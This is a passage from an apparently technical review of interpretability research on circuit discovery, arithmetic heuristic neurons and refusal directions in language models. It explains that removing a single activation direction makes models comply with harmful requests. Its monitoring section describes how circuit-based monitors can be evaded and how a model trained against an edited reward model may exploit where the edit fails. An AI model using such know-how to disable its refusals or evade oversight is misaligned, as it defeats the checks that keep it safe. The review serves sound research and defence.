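Suppose instead that the statement circuit scores 0.45 on questions and the other three numbers stay the same. The shortfall is 0.43, far above the noise, but it appears in only one direction of transfer. Questions may need an extra step, the question circuit may just be larger, or the search on statements may have gone badly. The researcher can check the last two explanations by repeating both searches with the same number of edges in each circuit. To test for an extra step, the researcher can add the edges found only for questions to the statement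 circuit, and separately ablate them in the full model. If those edges perform an extra step, adding them should raise the statement circuit's score on questions, and ablating them should make the full model worse on questions but not on statements.

Finally, suppose the question circuit's score also drops on statements, to 0.40. Neither circuit can then replace the other, so interchangeable routes no longer explain the result, and the model probably uses two mechanisms. These mechanisms could still carry out the same computation with different heads. Transfer tests can't distinguish this from the use of two different algorithms, because they only measure whether a circuit contains the parts it needs.

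### Controls

The most important control is repeating the search on one group. Resampling the test prompts can't replace this, because it leaves the circuits unchanged. Bayat Makou and colleagues also recommend keeping only the edges that appear in most of the searches. A better scoring method also helps. *Demystifying Variance* introduces one whose circuits were at least as stable across new samples as EAP-IG's, and often more stable.

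A researcher who finds no difference between two groups should also show that the same procedure detects a difference where one exists. The small transformers that Bayat Makou and colleagues trained on two rules served this purpose. The known difference should be about as subtle as the suspected one. Two unrelated tasks, such as IOI and addition, are a weak check because their circuits differ so much that almost any test would detect the difference. A subtler comparison is hard to arrange in an ordinary language model because researchers know the true mechanism of so few tasks.

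The model also has to perform about equally well on both groups. Rai and colleagues kept only tasks on which each model had reasonable accuracy, but two groups can both meet that standard while the model is much more confident on one than the other. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the full model favours the right name by 4.0 logits in statements and 0.5 in questions, and the fully ablated model favours neither name. A circuit that falls 0.3 logits short on both groups has a faithfulness of 0.93 on statements and 0.40 on questions. Those scores would suggest two mechanisms, even though the circuit falls short by the same amount on both.

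Zhang and colleagues tested a circuit with 2% of the edges in Llama-3.1-8B on multiple-choice science questions. The circuit agreed with 80.0% of the model's correct answers and 54.9% of its errors. But it agreed with only 46.7% of the correct answers that the model gave by margins as narrow as those of its errors. The circuit was therefore weak on close decisions, not on errors in particular. Researchers can match two groups of prompts by margin in the same way before they compare circuits.

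### Ablation, swaps and predicted errors

Selective ablation tests the parts inside the working model, which transfer can't do. If removing one set of edges impairs performance on questions but not on statements, and removing another does the reverse, a general loss of ability can't explain both results. One such result alone is weaker evidence, because questions might be harder and so be affected first by any damage.

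If ablating a part does no harm, a researcher should also ablate the suspected backup heads before concluding that the part plays no role. Harm to both groups doesn't show that they share a computation, since the ablated set may include MLP blocks that nearly every task needs. Testing the same ablation on a third, unrelated task can reveal whether it does.

Of these experiments, only swapping internal states between groups targets the algorithm itself. For statements and questions, the researcher would swap the repeated name's position signal between the two groups in both directions, as with the two name orders, using names that played no part in finding the signal. Even if these swaps succeed, the variable may not be native to the model. If they fail, the result is informative only if swaps within each group succeed, because otherwise the researcher may have looked in the wrong place.

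Researchers can test a proposed algorithm by using it to predict the model's errors on new variants of a task. They write down what the algorithm implies for untried prompts, then run them. This last step needs no access to the model's internals, and the test is difficult to pass by accident. Predictions from the three-step IOI algorithm for sentences that repeat both names were mostly wrong. A correct prediction is less decisive than a wrong one, since two algorithms can imply the same mistakes.

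Models also make few errors on the well-defined tasks that researchers prefer. Zhang and colleagues needed 100,000 sentences to collect 884 errors on IOI, and they left out addition because the models made only seven errors on the benchmark's test set. New variants of these tasks help because models usually make more mistakes on unfamiliar prompts.

### Rewording "the circuit for task T is C"

The sentence "C is the circuit for task T", or something close to it, summarises many circuit studies. "The" implies that no other circuit would do, "for" implies that C serves this task more than others, and "task T" covers every prompt that people would call an instance of T. Each of these three claims needs its own evidence. The table gives weaker sentences that particular results support.

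| Result | Sentence it supports |
|---|---|
| High average faithfulness on new prompts from the same templates | With this ablation, C recovers 87% of the model's average preference for the right answer on these templates. |
| Ablating C does more damage than ablating random sets of the same size | On these templates, the model depends on at least some of C. |
| Repeated searches give circuits that work on one another's prompts | C is one of several circuits that suffice. |
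| Circuits for two variants transfer in both directions | We found no difference between these variants above our noise floor. |
| Ablating C harms T much more than the other tasks tested | C matters more for T than for those tasks. |
| Swaps between variants have the predicted effect, also on new content | One algorithm predicts how the model responds to these swaps on both variants. |
| C gives the model's wrong answers on the same prompts | C also accounts for most of the model's errors on these prompts. |

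The first two sentences are well supported for the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues found for indirect object identification (IOI). The last sentence is false, because the circuit reproduces about 15% of the errors.

*Demystifying Variance* suggests redefining "task" as a collection of prompts that engage the same circuit. Tasks would then correspond to circuits by definition, but researchers would still have to find out by experiment which prompts belong together. Grouping prompts by edge overlap would split many tasks that have one computation but several interchangeable circuits.

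Two position papers from 2026 argue on general grounds for more careful wording. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort claims by the kind of question they answer. An association ("this activity predicts refusal") doesn't show that changing the activity would change refusal. An intervention shows that it does, but only for the prompts and the change tested. It doesn't show that the mechanism is the only one or that the effect extends to requests worded in new ways. In their terms, circuit discovery typically aims to show that a circuit is a key part of a behaviour's cause, but shows only that ablating the circuit changes the behaviour on the prompts tested.

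Joshi and colleagues regard claims of the form "on this prompt, changing that activity would have led to a refusal" as largely unverifiable without special data. This seems too pessimistic for a single prompt, because a researcher can run the same prompt again with the change in place. The difficulty is in extending the result to other prompts, as Joshi and colleagues also say.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, want authors to list the assumptions that lead from a result to a causal claim. For activation patching they name three:

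- The circuit includes every route by which the behaviour arises.
- Patching doesn't switch on routes that are normally inactive.
- The measure captures the behaviour that the claim is about.

Backup heads violate the second assumption, and interchangeable circuits put the first in doubt. Authors should say which assumption they tested and how their conclusion would change if that assumption were false.

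Their evidence that the field neglects this is weak. One of them coded ten papers chosen for the purpose and found that none had a separate section on such assumptions. Two coders then found the same in 30 papers, but they had only titles, abstracts and publication details, where nobody would expect such a section. Wang and colleagues are also a poor example of neglect, since they tested whether their circuit was complete and reported that it wasn't. The proposal doesn't depend on the audit, and following it would add about a paragraph to a paper.

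### Editing, steering and monitoring

How much of this matters in practice depends on how someone wants to use the circuit. A person who edits a model's weights to improve its arithmetic doesn't need the circuit to be the only one for arithmetic. The edit only has to work on the problems users will pose and leave other abilities unchanged, and both can be measured directly. A high faithfulness score doesn't guarantee either, because the circuit may omit routes that the model uses for other wordings and may include parts that most other tasks need.

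Removing a behaviour is harder than improving one, because the developer has to disable every route to it. Evidence that a circuit is sufficient for the behaviour doesn't help, because other routes may exist. The useful test is to ablate the circuit and search again for whatever still produces the behaviour.

The failed agreement example in *Demystifying Variance* suggests that steering a model by changing activity inside a circuit is most at risk from wordings that nobody sampled. Before relying on such an intervention, a developer should divide the test prompts by wording, subject and difficulty and check its effect on the worst group. If one group responds in the opposite direction, the average effect is a poor guide, and the developer may need a separate intervention for that group.

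A monitor would read a circuit's activity and raise an alarm when the model starts to do something unwanted. This use is the most demanding, because the monitor misses the behaviour whenever it arises by another route. Averages give almost no information about how often that happens. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculated how many prompts are needed to bound rare failures. With 1,049 random prompts, there is a 95% probability that the divergence at the sample's 99.5th percentile is at least as high as the true 99th percentile. That is a modest number of prompts, so researchers have little excuse for reporting only the mean.

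The bound holds only for prompts drawn at random from the same source. People trying to evade a monitor choose their prompts, and training can have a similar effect. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a reward model, which scores another model's answers during training. If developers edit a circuit in the reward model to bring its scores closer to human values, the model being trained may learn to produce exactly the answers for which the edit fails.

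## Arithmetic and other tasks solved by many heuristics at once

Transfer tests suit a model that handles some prompts of a task in one way and the rest in another. A model may also use several methods on the same prompt, and arithmetic is the best-known candidate. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argue that language models calculate with a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of simple rules about numbers that each make the right answer slightly more likely. On their account, addition is not a single computation in the model, although people learn it as one procedure.

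### Neurons that respond to number patterns

The researchers studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B. Each prompt was a bare calculation such as "226 − 68 =", and they kept only calculations whose answer is a single token. Their most detailed results are for Llama3-8B.

In this model, just six attention heads are enough for addition, subtraction or division, and twenty for multiplication. Three heads serve all four operations. At the final "=", one of them attends to the first number, one to the operator and one to the second number, and they copy this information to that position. MLP blocks in the second half of the network then produce the answer. To check this, the researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to read the answer from the model's activity. It succeeded only at the final position, from about layer 16 of 32.

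About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, are enough for high faithfulness when the other neurons in those later MLP blocks are set to their average activity. Each neuron activates when its input matches some pattern, and then adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. That vector can raise the logits of particular tokens. Nikankin and colleagues plotted each important neuron's activation for every pair of numbers and checked which number tokens its vector promotes.

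Many of the neurons activate in patterns that a person can recognise. One in layer 24 is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range. The researchers call this a direct heuristic. An indirect heuristic depends on only one of the two numbers, for example on whether the first is even, and often supplies information to later layers without raising the logits of particular answers.

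### One subtraction

In "226 − 68 =", the first MLP block adds facts about each number at that number's position. One of its neurons responds to numbers above 100, such as 226, and another to numbers that end in 8, such as 68. The three shared heads carry the two numbers and the minus sign to the final position, where the layer-24 neuron becomes active because the answer is 158. A rough estimate of the difference would be enough to activate this neuron, but it raises the scores of all the numbers from 150 to 180, which leaves 31 candidates.

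Other neurons raise the logits of other sets of numbers that include 158. In a hypothetical example, three rules each add one logit to every number that fits them.

| Candidate | Between 150 and 180 | Ends in 8 | Leaves 2 when divided by 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 161 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 128 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Only 158 fits all three rules, so it scores highest, even though no single rule is enough to identify it. Without the first rule, 158 would tie with 128, and without the last, it would tie with 168. A real model has many more rules, so it can often lose one and still get the answer right.

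### Classifying and removing the neurons

To find out how common such neurons are, Nikankin and colleagues wrote a list of possible rules by looking at examples. The rules cover five kinds of pattern:

- a number lies in a certain range
- a number leaves a certain remainder
- a number has certain digits in certain places
- the two operands (the numbers in the calculation) are equal
- the result of a division belongs to a small set of unrelated numbers

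They then compared every important neuron with every rule. If a rule covers k of the possible prompts, they took the k prompts on which the neuron was most active and calculated

score = (number of prompts in both lists) / k

For direct heuristics, the researchers first multiplied the neuron's activity by its effect on the logit of the right answer. A neuron counts as implementing a rule if its score for that rule is at least 0.6, and it can implement several rules. By this standard, 91% of the 3,200 top neurons for each operation implement at least one rule.

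That share is probably too high. There are 83 remainder rules alone for each operand and for the result, so every neuron has many chances to match a rule. The threshold is also easier to reach for broad rules. A rule such as "the first number is even" covers about half of all prompts, so a neuron with random activity would score about 0.5. The researchers chose the threshold by estimating misclassifications by hand, and they acknowledge that people defined the categories.

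Ablation is a better test of whether the rules matter. For each rule, the researchers set all its neurons to zero and measured accuracy on 100 prompts that the rule covers and 100 that it doesn't. On average, accuracy fell by 29 points from 95% on the covered prompts, and by less on the others. The selection of neurons partly explains this difference, because they had to be most active on covered prompts, and zeroing an inactive neuron changes nothing. But the experiment also shows that the neurons' activity affects the answers, which the selection didn't guarantee.

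In a second experiment, the researchers chose which neurons to ablate separately for each prompt. For "226 − 68 =", they listed all the rules that apply to 226, 68 and the answer, 158, then ablated the neurons that fit those rules best. This lowered accuracy much more than ablating the same number of neurons whose rules didn't apply. Someone who knows only the numbers in a calculation can therefore predict fairly well which neurons it depends on.

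The rules also help explain mistakes, though less clearly. On average, more heuristic neurons had a rule that applied in 50 calculations Llama3-8B got wrong than in 50 it got right. But in the wrong ones, those neurons together contributed slightly less to the logit of the right answer. So the mistakes seem to happen because some neurons fail to respond when their rule applies, or favour the right number too weakly, rather than because the model lacks rules for the hard cases.

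These results come from models released between 2021 and 2024, which had to answer immediately, without writing out any steps. GPT-J got only 23% of the additions and 9% of the subtractions right, so its rules come from a model that mostly can't subtract. Llama3-8B got 97% and 96% right. Nikankin and colleagues also warn that a model that reads numbers digit by digit might calculate differently, since the column methods taught in school depend on separating the digits.

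### The same calculation in symbols, words and code

If the rules depend on how a problem is written, the model might need one set for "226 − 68 =" and another for a word problem about the same subtraction. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) tested this in Llama-3-8B and two smaller Llama models in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*. They wrote each calculation as symbols, as a word problem and as Python code, and ranked the important neurons separately for each format. The three lists overlapped most when they included only the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer. Lower-ranked neurons were more specific to one format.

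For addition and subtraction, keeping only the shared neurons, about 100 to 500 per layer, recovered nearly all of the model's behaviour when attention heads and earlier layers were left intact. Removing the shared neurons damaged performance in all three formats, while removing random neurons had little effect. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* had found similar circuits for calculating in digits and in number words, and this result extends the similarity to individual neurons and to code.

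The models are still much better at some formats than others. Llama-3.2-1B solved 21% of multiplication problems written in symbols and 73% of the same problems written in code. To find out why, Naganna and colleagues took calculations that a model solved in one format but not another, and copied the shared neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one. In Llama-3-8B, this corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions in symbols, and 80% to 85% of the multiplications. They conclude that the formats use the same circuit, and that the failures come from differences in its state.

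The experiment is better evidence for a shared final stage than for that conclusion. The copied activity came from layer 16 onwards, and a probe can read the answer with better than 50% accuracy from layer 19. The copied activity therefore probably contains the finished answer, which would correct the output whatever had gone wrong earlier. The failure could still lie in separate machinery for reading symbols or word problems. If the copied activity does contain the answer, copying activity from a calculation with a different answer should make the model give that answer instead.

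It is also less certain that the shared neurons do the same thing in each format. Only 30.6% were classified under exactly the same families of rules in all three formats. The average overlap between two formats was higher, at 0.75. But a family such as "the result lies in some range" doesn't specify the range, so a neuron could respond to different ranges in code and in symbols and still count as consistent.

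Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Readout*, looked for the directions that carry the answer in Gemma4-12B, a more recent model that reads text and images and writes numbers digit by digit. Directions found on additions had about 77% of the full effect when the researchers used them to swap the answers of subtractions, and vice versa. Between text and images of the same operation, the figure was only 53%, but it rose to 91% once they rotated and rescaled the directions. The model therefore arranges numbers similarly for text and images, but along different directions. The researchers intervened at layer 43 of 48, where the answer is largely settled, so their results provide little evidence about whether a bag of rules produced it.

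### Alternative and parallel mechanisms

A language model with several mechanisms for one task may use different ones on different prompts, as when it treats IOI sentences with names and with letters differently. It may also use several on the same prompt and combine their outputs. According to Nikankin and colleagues, models do both in arithmetic, using many rules together in every calculation and a different selection of rules depending on the numbers.

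Factual recall is a clearer case of parallel mechanisms. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) studies how Pythia-2.8B completes prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". Some attention heads attend to the subject and raise the logits of words connected with the Colosseum, such as "Italy" and "Rome". Others attend to "country" and raise the logits of many countries, with no preference for the right one. A third group does both, and the MLP blocks also raise many countries. "Italy" gets the highest logit because all four sources raise it. Across 106 prompts, the four sources contributed 18%, 24%, 27% and 30% of the right answer's logit, respectively. The subject heads are active even when their information is irrelevant. For example, a head that raises "basketball" for Michael Jordan also does so when the prompt asks for his country.

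The mechanisms are easier to tell apart in entity binding, because they can point to different answers. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) gave models lists such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea" and asked what Tim loves. They then inserted the internal state from a second prompt, which asked about Ann and in which she came second and loved pie. If the model looks up a position, it should answer "jam", the second item in the original list. If it looks up the name, it should answer "ale", which Ann loves in the original list. If it follows a direct pointer to the answer, it should answer "pie". All three effects occurred in nine models. Position dominated at both ends of a list of 20 but accounted for only about 20% of the answers in the middle. A formula that added the three signals, with weights that depended on position, matched Gemma-2-2B's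 output with a similarity of 0.95 out of 1, compared with 0.44 for position alone.

Dividing the prompts into groups can separate mechanisms that the model uses on different prompts, but not mechanisms that it always uses together. If every prompt uses all the mechanisms, a search on any group will find the same combined circuit, and that circuit will transfer perfectly to the other groups. Rai and colleagues found that circuits identified on one variant of their arithmetic task stayed faithful on the others. We would expect this result whether the model had a single way of adding or many rules that it always used together.

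Scoring each prompt separately can show that a prompt depends on two edges, but not whether these belong to one mechanism or two. Grouping calculations by rule doesn't isolate the rules either, because calculations with a result between 150 and 180 all share one rule, but each also uses its own selection of others. Even ten yes-or-no rules could produce 1,024 different selections, and nearly all of them would combine several rules.

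Chughtai and colleagues give a toy example that suggests how to separate heuristics that act together. A model could recognise multiples of 6 by adding 1 to the logit for "true" if a number is even, adding another 1 if it is divisible by 3, and fixing the logit for "false" at 1.5. Every multiple of 6 triggers both rules, so separating them requires other numbers, such as 4 and 9, which each trigger only one. More generally, researchers can look for inputs or interventions that make the suspected mechanisms behave differently, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues did by making each one predict a different word.

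Measuring how far the model prefers "Italy" to "Spain" misses most of the contribution from heads that raise the scores of all countries about equally. Chughtai and colleagues point out that comparing "Mary" with "John" in IOI has the same limitation.

### One mechanism or many

The bag of heuristics is arguably a single mechanism with many parts. The same three heads supply its inputs, and all the rules contribute to the same logits at the same position. No range or remainder rule could do the task alone.

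On this view, the rules might even be fragments of a proper algorithm. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, which include two of the models discussed above. They found that the models represent a number by its position along a line and on four circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. Adding two numbers then amounts to adding their rotations on each circle. For 27 + 64, on the circle with period 10, 27 is seven tenths of a turn and 64 is four tenths. Together they make one full turn and one tenth, so the last digit is 1. On the circle with period 100, the same procedure gives 91.

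They tested this in GPT-J by running a calculation with the wrong first number, then inserting their nine-parameter description of the right one. This raised the right answer's logit by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they inserted the model's real activity. A neuron that reads one of these circles could appear to follow a rule about even numbers or last digits, so the two accounts may partly describe the same neurons at different levels. They don't match completely, because Nikankin and colleagues show a neuron in Llama3-8B that responds when the result of a subtraction is divisible by 8, and none of the four circles repeats every 8. The circles may also matter less in newer models. Juan and colleagues report that the directions most like the circles recover 84% of the effect of swapping answers in Llama3.1-8B, but only 23% in Gemma4-12B.

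The parts can be removed separately and fail separately, which suggests that they are many mechanisms. Ablating the neurons for one rule mostly harms the calculations that rule covers, and one neuron can miss a case while the others respond. In factual recall, disconnecting any one of the four sources from the output raised the model's loss on all eight relations that Chughtai and colleagues list, by between 11% and 714%. The parts' shared inputs and outputs are weak evidence that they form a single mechanism. Everything a transformer does at one position reads from the same residual stream and writes to the same logits, so that standard would make the whole model one mechanism.

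But the fact that two parts can fail separately is weak evidence by itself that they are separate mechanisms. In pencil-and-paper addition, a person can get the tens column wrong and the units right without having two ways of adding. A better test is whether a part could give the answer without the others. The rule for results between 150 and 180 couldn't, so it is more natural to call it part of a mechanism. Looking up Ann by name and following a pointer each yield a single answer, so they are better candidates for separate mechanisms working in parallel. However, Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that these signals strengthen or suppress one another when they point to nearby items, so even they aren't fully independent. Factual recall falls in between, because some subject heads retrieve the right answer by themselves, while the heads that raise the scores of every country can't.

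The difference matters for removing an ability. If several mechanisms can each do the task alone, all of them have to be disabled, but if none can, it is enough to damage a sufficient number of them. In Pythia-6.9B, ablating the 25 most relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

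## Refusing harmful requests

"Refusing harmful requests" covers three operations that can occur separately: recognising that a request is harmful, deciding not to comply, and wording the reply. This makes it a looser label than addition, whose rules all contribute to one number. A model can refuse a harmless request. For example, Llama-3-8B refused to answer "How do I strangle options to maximise my money?", a question about a trading strategy. A model can also recognise that a request is harmful and still comply.

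Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, built a taxonomy that separates what a reply does, the reason it gives and its wording. They judge what a reply does by whether it delivers what the user asked for, not by what it says it will do. The reason may be inability, the provider's policy or the wrongness of the request, and the wording may include an apology or an offer of something else. They sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models, which complied fully or partly 21% of the time. Most of the models mainly gave ethical reasons for refusing. In another 2% of cases, a safety filter blocked the request, so the model gave no reply.

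Many experiments on refusal count stock phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", which measures the decision to refuse only indirectly. Models also decline for reasons unrelated to harm, such as when a question has no known answer or is too vague. If the same parts of the model handle these cases too, some of what researchers call a refusal circuit produces refusals in general.

### One direction for many requests

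The main evidence that refusal is a single computation comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024). The researchers averaged a chat model's activity over harmful prompts and over harmless ones, and took the difference as a candidate refusal direction. Chat models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions, but refused far fewer when the researchers removed this direction from the models' activity. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless instructions. They concluded that a single direction is both necessary and sufficient for refusal, and they found one in a wide range of open models.

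This suggests that harmful requests of every kind raise the same internal signal, which makes the model refuse. If so, "refusal" would name a single computation, at least in its last stage.

Later work found that the direction isn't unique. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used optimisation to search for other directions with the same effects. They found whole cones of them. A cone contains every mixture

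λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ

of n perpendicular directions b, where no λ is negative and at least one is positive. In all the models they tested, they found cones of up to five dimensions in which the directions they sampled affected refusal.

Perpendicular directions can still depend on each other, because later layers may mix them. Wollschläger and colleagues found two perpendicular refusal directions where removing either one weakened the other in later layers. They therefore set a stricter standard: two directions are independent only if removing one doesn't change the strength of the other in any layer. Several directions came close to meeting this standard. Each additional direction had a smaller effect on refusal, but removing several together had a larger effect than removing one. They conclude that refusal has multiple independent mechanisms.

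The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. A search that optimises for an effect can find directions the model seldom uses, just as the searches for IOI subgraphs found wirings that work only in isolation. Wollschläger and colleagues showed that text input can change the strength of one of their directions, but they had optimised the text to do so. They also acknowledge that they optimised every direction towards the same target replies. They had produced those replies by intervening on the original direction, so the search favoured directions that imitate it. The results show that more than one direction can control refusal, but it is still unclear how many of them matter when a model reads an ordinary harmful request.

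### Harm and refusal at different positions

The direction found in 2024 could represent harm, refusal or both, since the models refused the same prompts that were harmful. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) distinguished the two by studying prompts that were harmful but accepted, or harmless but refused. They used the chat versions of Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B and Qwen2-7B.

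They read the model's activity at two positions. One is the last token of the user's request. The other is the last token of the whole prompt, which includes a few fixed markers that tell the model to begin its reply. At each position they calculated the average activity for refused harmful prompts and for accepted harmless prompts. They then placed a new prompt with activity h by

s(h) = cos(h, average for refused harmful) − cos(h, average for accepted harmless)

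Here cos is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. A positive s means the prompt is closer to the refused harmful prompts.

| Prompt | At the end of the request | At the end of the whole prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but the model complied | Closer to refused harmful prompts | Closer to accepted harmless prompts |
| Harmless, but the model refused | Closer to accepted harmless prompts | Closer to refused harmful prompts |

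So activity clusters by harmfulness at the first position and by the model's response at the second, although in Llama2 the second pattern appears only in later layers. When the researchers trained the models on examples of complying with harmful requests, the models began to comply with new ones, but their activity at the end of the request still marked those requests as harmful.

These are correlations, but Zhao and colleagues also ran a causal test. They calculated a harmfulness direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second. In Llama2 the two have a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, yet adding either one can make a model refuse harmless requests. They then described a request to the model, asked "Could this user prompt cause harm?" and told it to answer "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction switched answers from "No" to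 "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No". The refusal direction therefore seems to make negative replies more likely whatever the question, while the harmfulness direction affects the model's judgment of harm.

The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because Zhao and colleagues added the harmfulness direction only to the text before the question but added the refusal direction to the whole prompt, since it had little effect otherwise. Adding the harmfulness direction also doesn't always cause refusal. It made Llama3 refuse up to 94% of harmless requests, but in the other two models it was much less effective than the refusal direction.

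The same researchers compared categories of harm, which bears most directly on whether the label refers to one computation. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average similarity of 0.6 to the harmfulness directions for other categories, while the refusal directions had an average similarity of 0.89. The researchers also subtracted harmfulness directions while asking the model whether requests from this category could cause harm. When they subtracted the category's own direction, the model answered "No" every time. It did so in only 32% of cases with the direction for political campaigning, and in 52% with an average over all categories. With the direction for adult content, however, it also answered "No" every time.

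This is good evidence that the activity at the end of a request differs by category, but some of the difference could come from subject matter. The harmless prompts were general instructions, so the difference between violent requests and harmless ones includes everything specific to the topic of violence. Removing that difference could make a request look harmless because it no longer looks violent, even if the model has one general detector for harm. The result also varies between models, as Llama2's harmfulness directions are more alike than those of the two newer models.

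### Eleven kinds of non-compliance

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, extended the comparison to refusals that have nothing to do with harm. They took prompts from four benchmarks and divided them into 11 categories:

- six concern safety or content policy, such as hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice
- two concern things the model can't do, including requests that treat it as a person
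- two concern requests that are incomplete or have no determinate answer
- one consists of harmless requests that sound dangerous

In Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B, they computed a direction for each category from 32 prompts that called for non-compliance and 32 harmless ones, using activity just before the reply. In Gemma, the directions for different categories typically had a similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were close to perpendicular. Small samples can't explain these differences, because directions computed from different prompts of a single category had an average similarity of at least 0.95. The safety directions were closer to one another than to those for inability or unclear requests.

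Despite these differences, adding any of the directions had nearly the same effect. Joad and colleagues used 200 test prompts, half of them harmful, chosen so that the unmodified model refused half of each kind. Every direction except the one for incomplete requests raised refusal of both harmful and harmless prompts to at least 85% in every model. They compare this shared effect to a single control knob.

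At these strengths, though, the model refuses nearly everything, so the test can reveal little difference between the directions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model refuses once 40 units are added along a shared direction. If a researcher adds 100 units along a category's direction, a direction with a similarity of 0.5 to the shared one contributes 50 units along it, and a direction with a similarity of 0.9 contributes 90, so both cause refusal. If the researcher adds only 50 units, they contribute 25 and 45, and only the second causes refusal. Joad and colleagues also tested weaker settings, where the directions for non-safety categories took effect somewhat more gradually but gave the same trade-off between refusing harmful and harmless prompts.

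Removing directions gave less uniform results. In Gemma, no single category's direction accounted for most of the refusals, but a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories did. This suggests that the categories share a component that no single category captures well. The results for the general safety direction are hard to reconcile. The researchers report that removing it largely eliminated safety refusals and left 30% to 50% of refusals in the non-safety categories from one benchmark. In a pooled test on harmful prompts, however, removing it changed only 2% to 14% of the refusals, depending on the model.

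The directions do clearly change the reason a model gives for refusing. The researchers took harmful prompts that each model already refused, added one direction at a time, and had another language model classify the replies. The table shows the most common type of reply for some of the directions and the share of 25 prompts that produced it.

| Direction computed from | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
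| Requests that treat the model as a person | Inability, 100% | Harm or ethics, 48% | Harm or ethics, 64% |
| Incomplete requests | Unclear request, 76% | Unclear request, 60% | No refusal, 60% |
| Requests for unsupported abilities | Inability, 100% | Unclear request, 40% | Inability, 84% |
| Help with crimes | Harm or ethics, 88% | Harm or ethics, 92% | Harm or ethics, 100% |

For example, when asked how to steal money from an old lady, a model steered by the first of these directions answered that it was an AI assistant and incapable of stealing. The stated reason is therefore poor evidence of why a model refused, and researchers who sort refusals by stated reason could be sorting only by wording.

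To see what the directions have in common, Joad and colleagues broke them down into sparse autoencoder features. A small core of features recurred across categories, while many others appeared in only one or a few and matched particular styles or subjects. Some of the shared features seemed to concern harm in one benchmark and inability in another, so a shared feature may not have a single meaning. The researchers examined only the position just before the reply, when the model may already have finished assessing the request, so these features provide little evidence of how it did so.

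### Refusals for lack of knowledge

Comparing refusals across benchmarks mixes the reason for refusing with differences in topic and style. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) controls for this with 213 matched sets of four prompts. Each set uses one form of request, such as asking how to find somebody's phone number. In the first prompt, the target doesn't exist, so the model should decline because it can't know the answer. In the second, the target is real but private, so the model should decline for safety. The other two prompts change the target so that an ordinary answer is appropriate.

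They tested three chat models and a version of each that they had trained further on both knowledge refusals and safety refusals. For each kind of refusal, they found a direction in each model by subtracting its activity on matched answerable prompts from its activity on the prompts for that kind of refusal. The similarity between the two directions was between 0.70 and 0.79 at the layer where they were most alike. Results were similar in two more recent models.

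Son and colleagues then split each direction into a part along the line midway between the two and a part perpendicular to it. The shared part had a length of 0.92 to 0.95, against 1 for the whole direction. But this isn't a second finding. For two directions of length 1 with similarity c, the lengths are always

shared part = √((1 + c)/2), separate part = √((1 − c)/2)

With c = 0.75, these come to 0.94 and 0.35. The 0.94 restates the same angle as c but makes the similarity look higher, since even a similarity of 0.5 would give a shared part of 0.87.

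The next test was whether a simple classifier trained on one type of refusal works on the other. A classifier trained to separate safety refusals from their controls was right on 80% to 86% of the knowledge prompts, about as accurate as on safety prompts. A classifier trained on knowledge refusals was right on only 58% to 63% of the safety prompts, not far above guessing. One plausible reason is that the prompts for knowledge refusals mention things that don't exist, so a classifier can use unfamiliar names to tell them from their controls. Unfamiliar names don't help it classify a request about a real person.

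Son and colleagues describe refusal as "commit-then-specify". The model first commits to refusing through a mechanism shared by both kinds of refusal, and features in the last layers then determine whether it gives ignorance or safety as the reason. They base this partly on a knowledge-specific direction along which the two kinds diverge only near the end of the network. When they translated the directions into vocabulary, the shared direction favoured words such as "sorry", while the difference between the two kinds separated words like "presently" from words like "illegal" and "privacy".

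The late divergence fits the wording stage well, but it doesn't show that the model commits to refusing before it has grounds to. The two directions differ even at the layer where they are most alike. Something must distinguish a private person from a fictional one early on, or the model would have no basis for refusing either request. The measurement also used the full size of each difference, and residual stream activity tends to grow with depth, which alone would make a gap look larger in late layers.

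Adding either direction generally made models refuse more often, though the effect was small in Gemma. The type-specific parts also changed the reason models gave, with the knowledge part leading to replies about missing information and the safety part to replies about harm. Son and colleagues illustrate this change with a single matched pair of prompts, so the 11-category study is better evidence for it.

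### The components behind one direction

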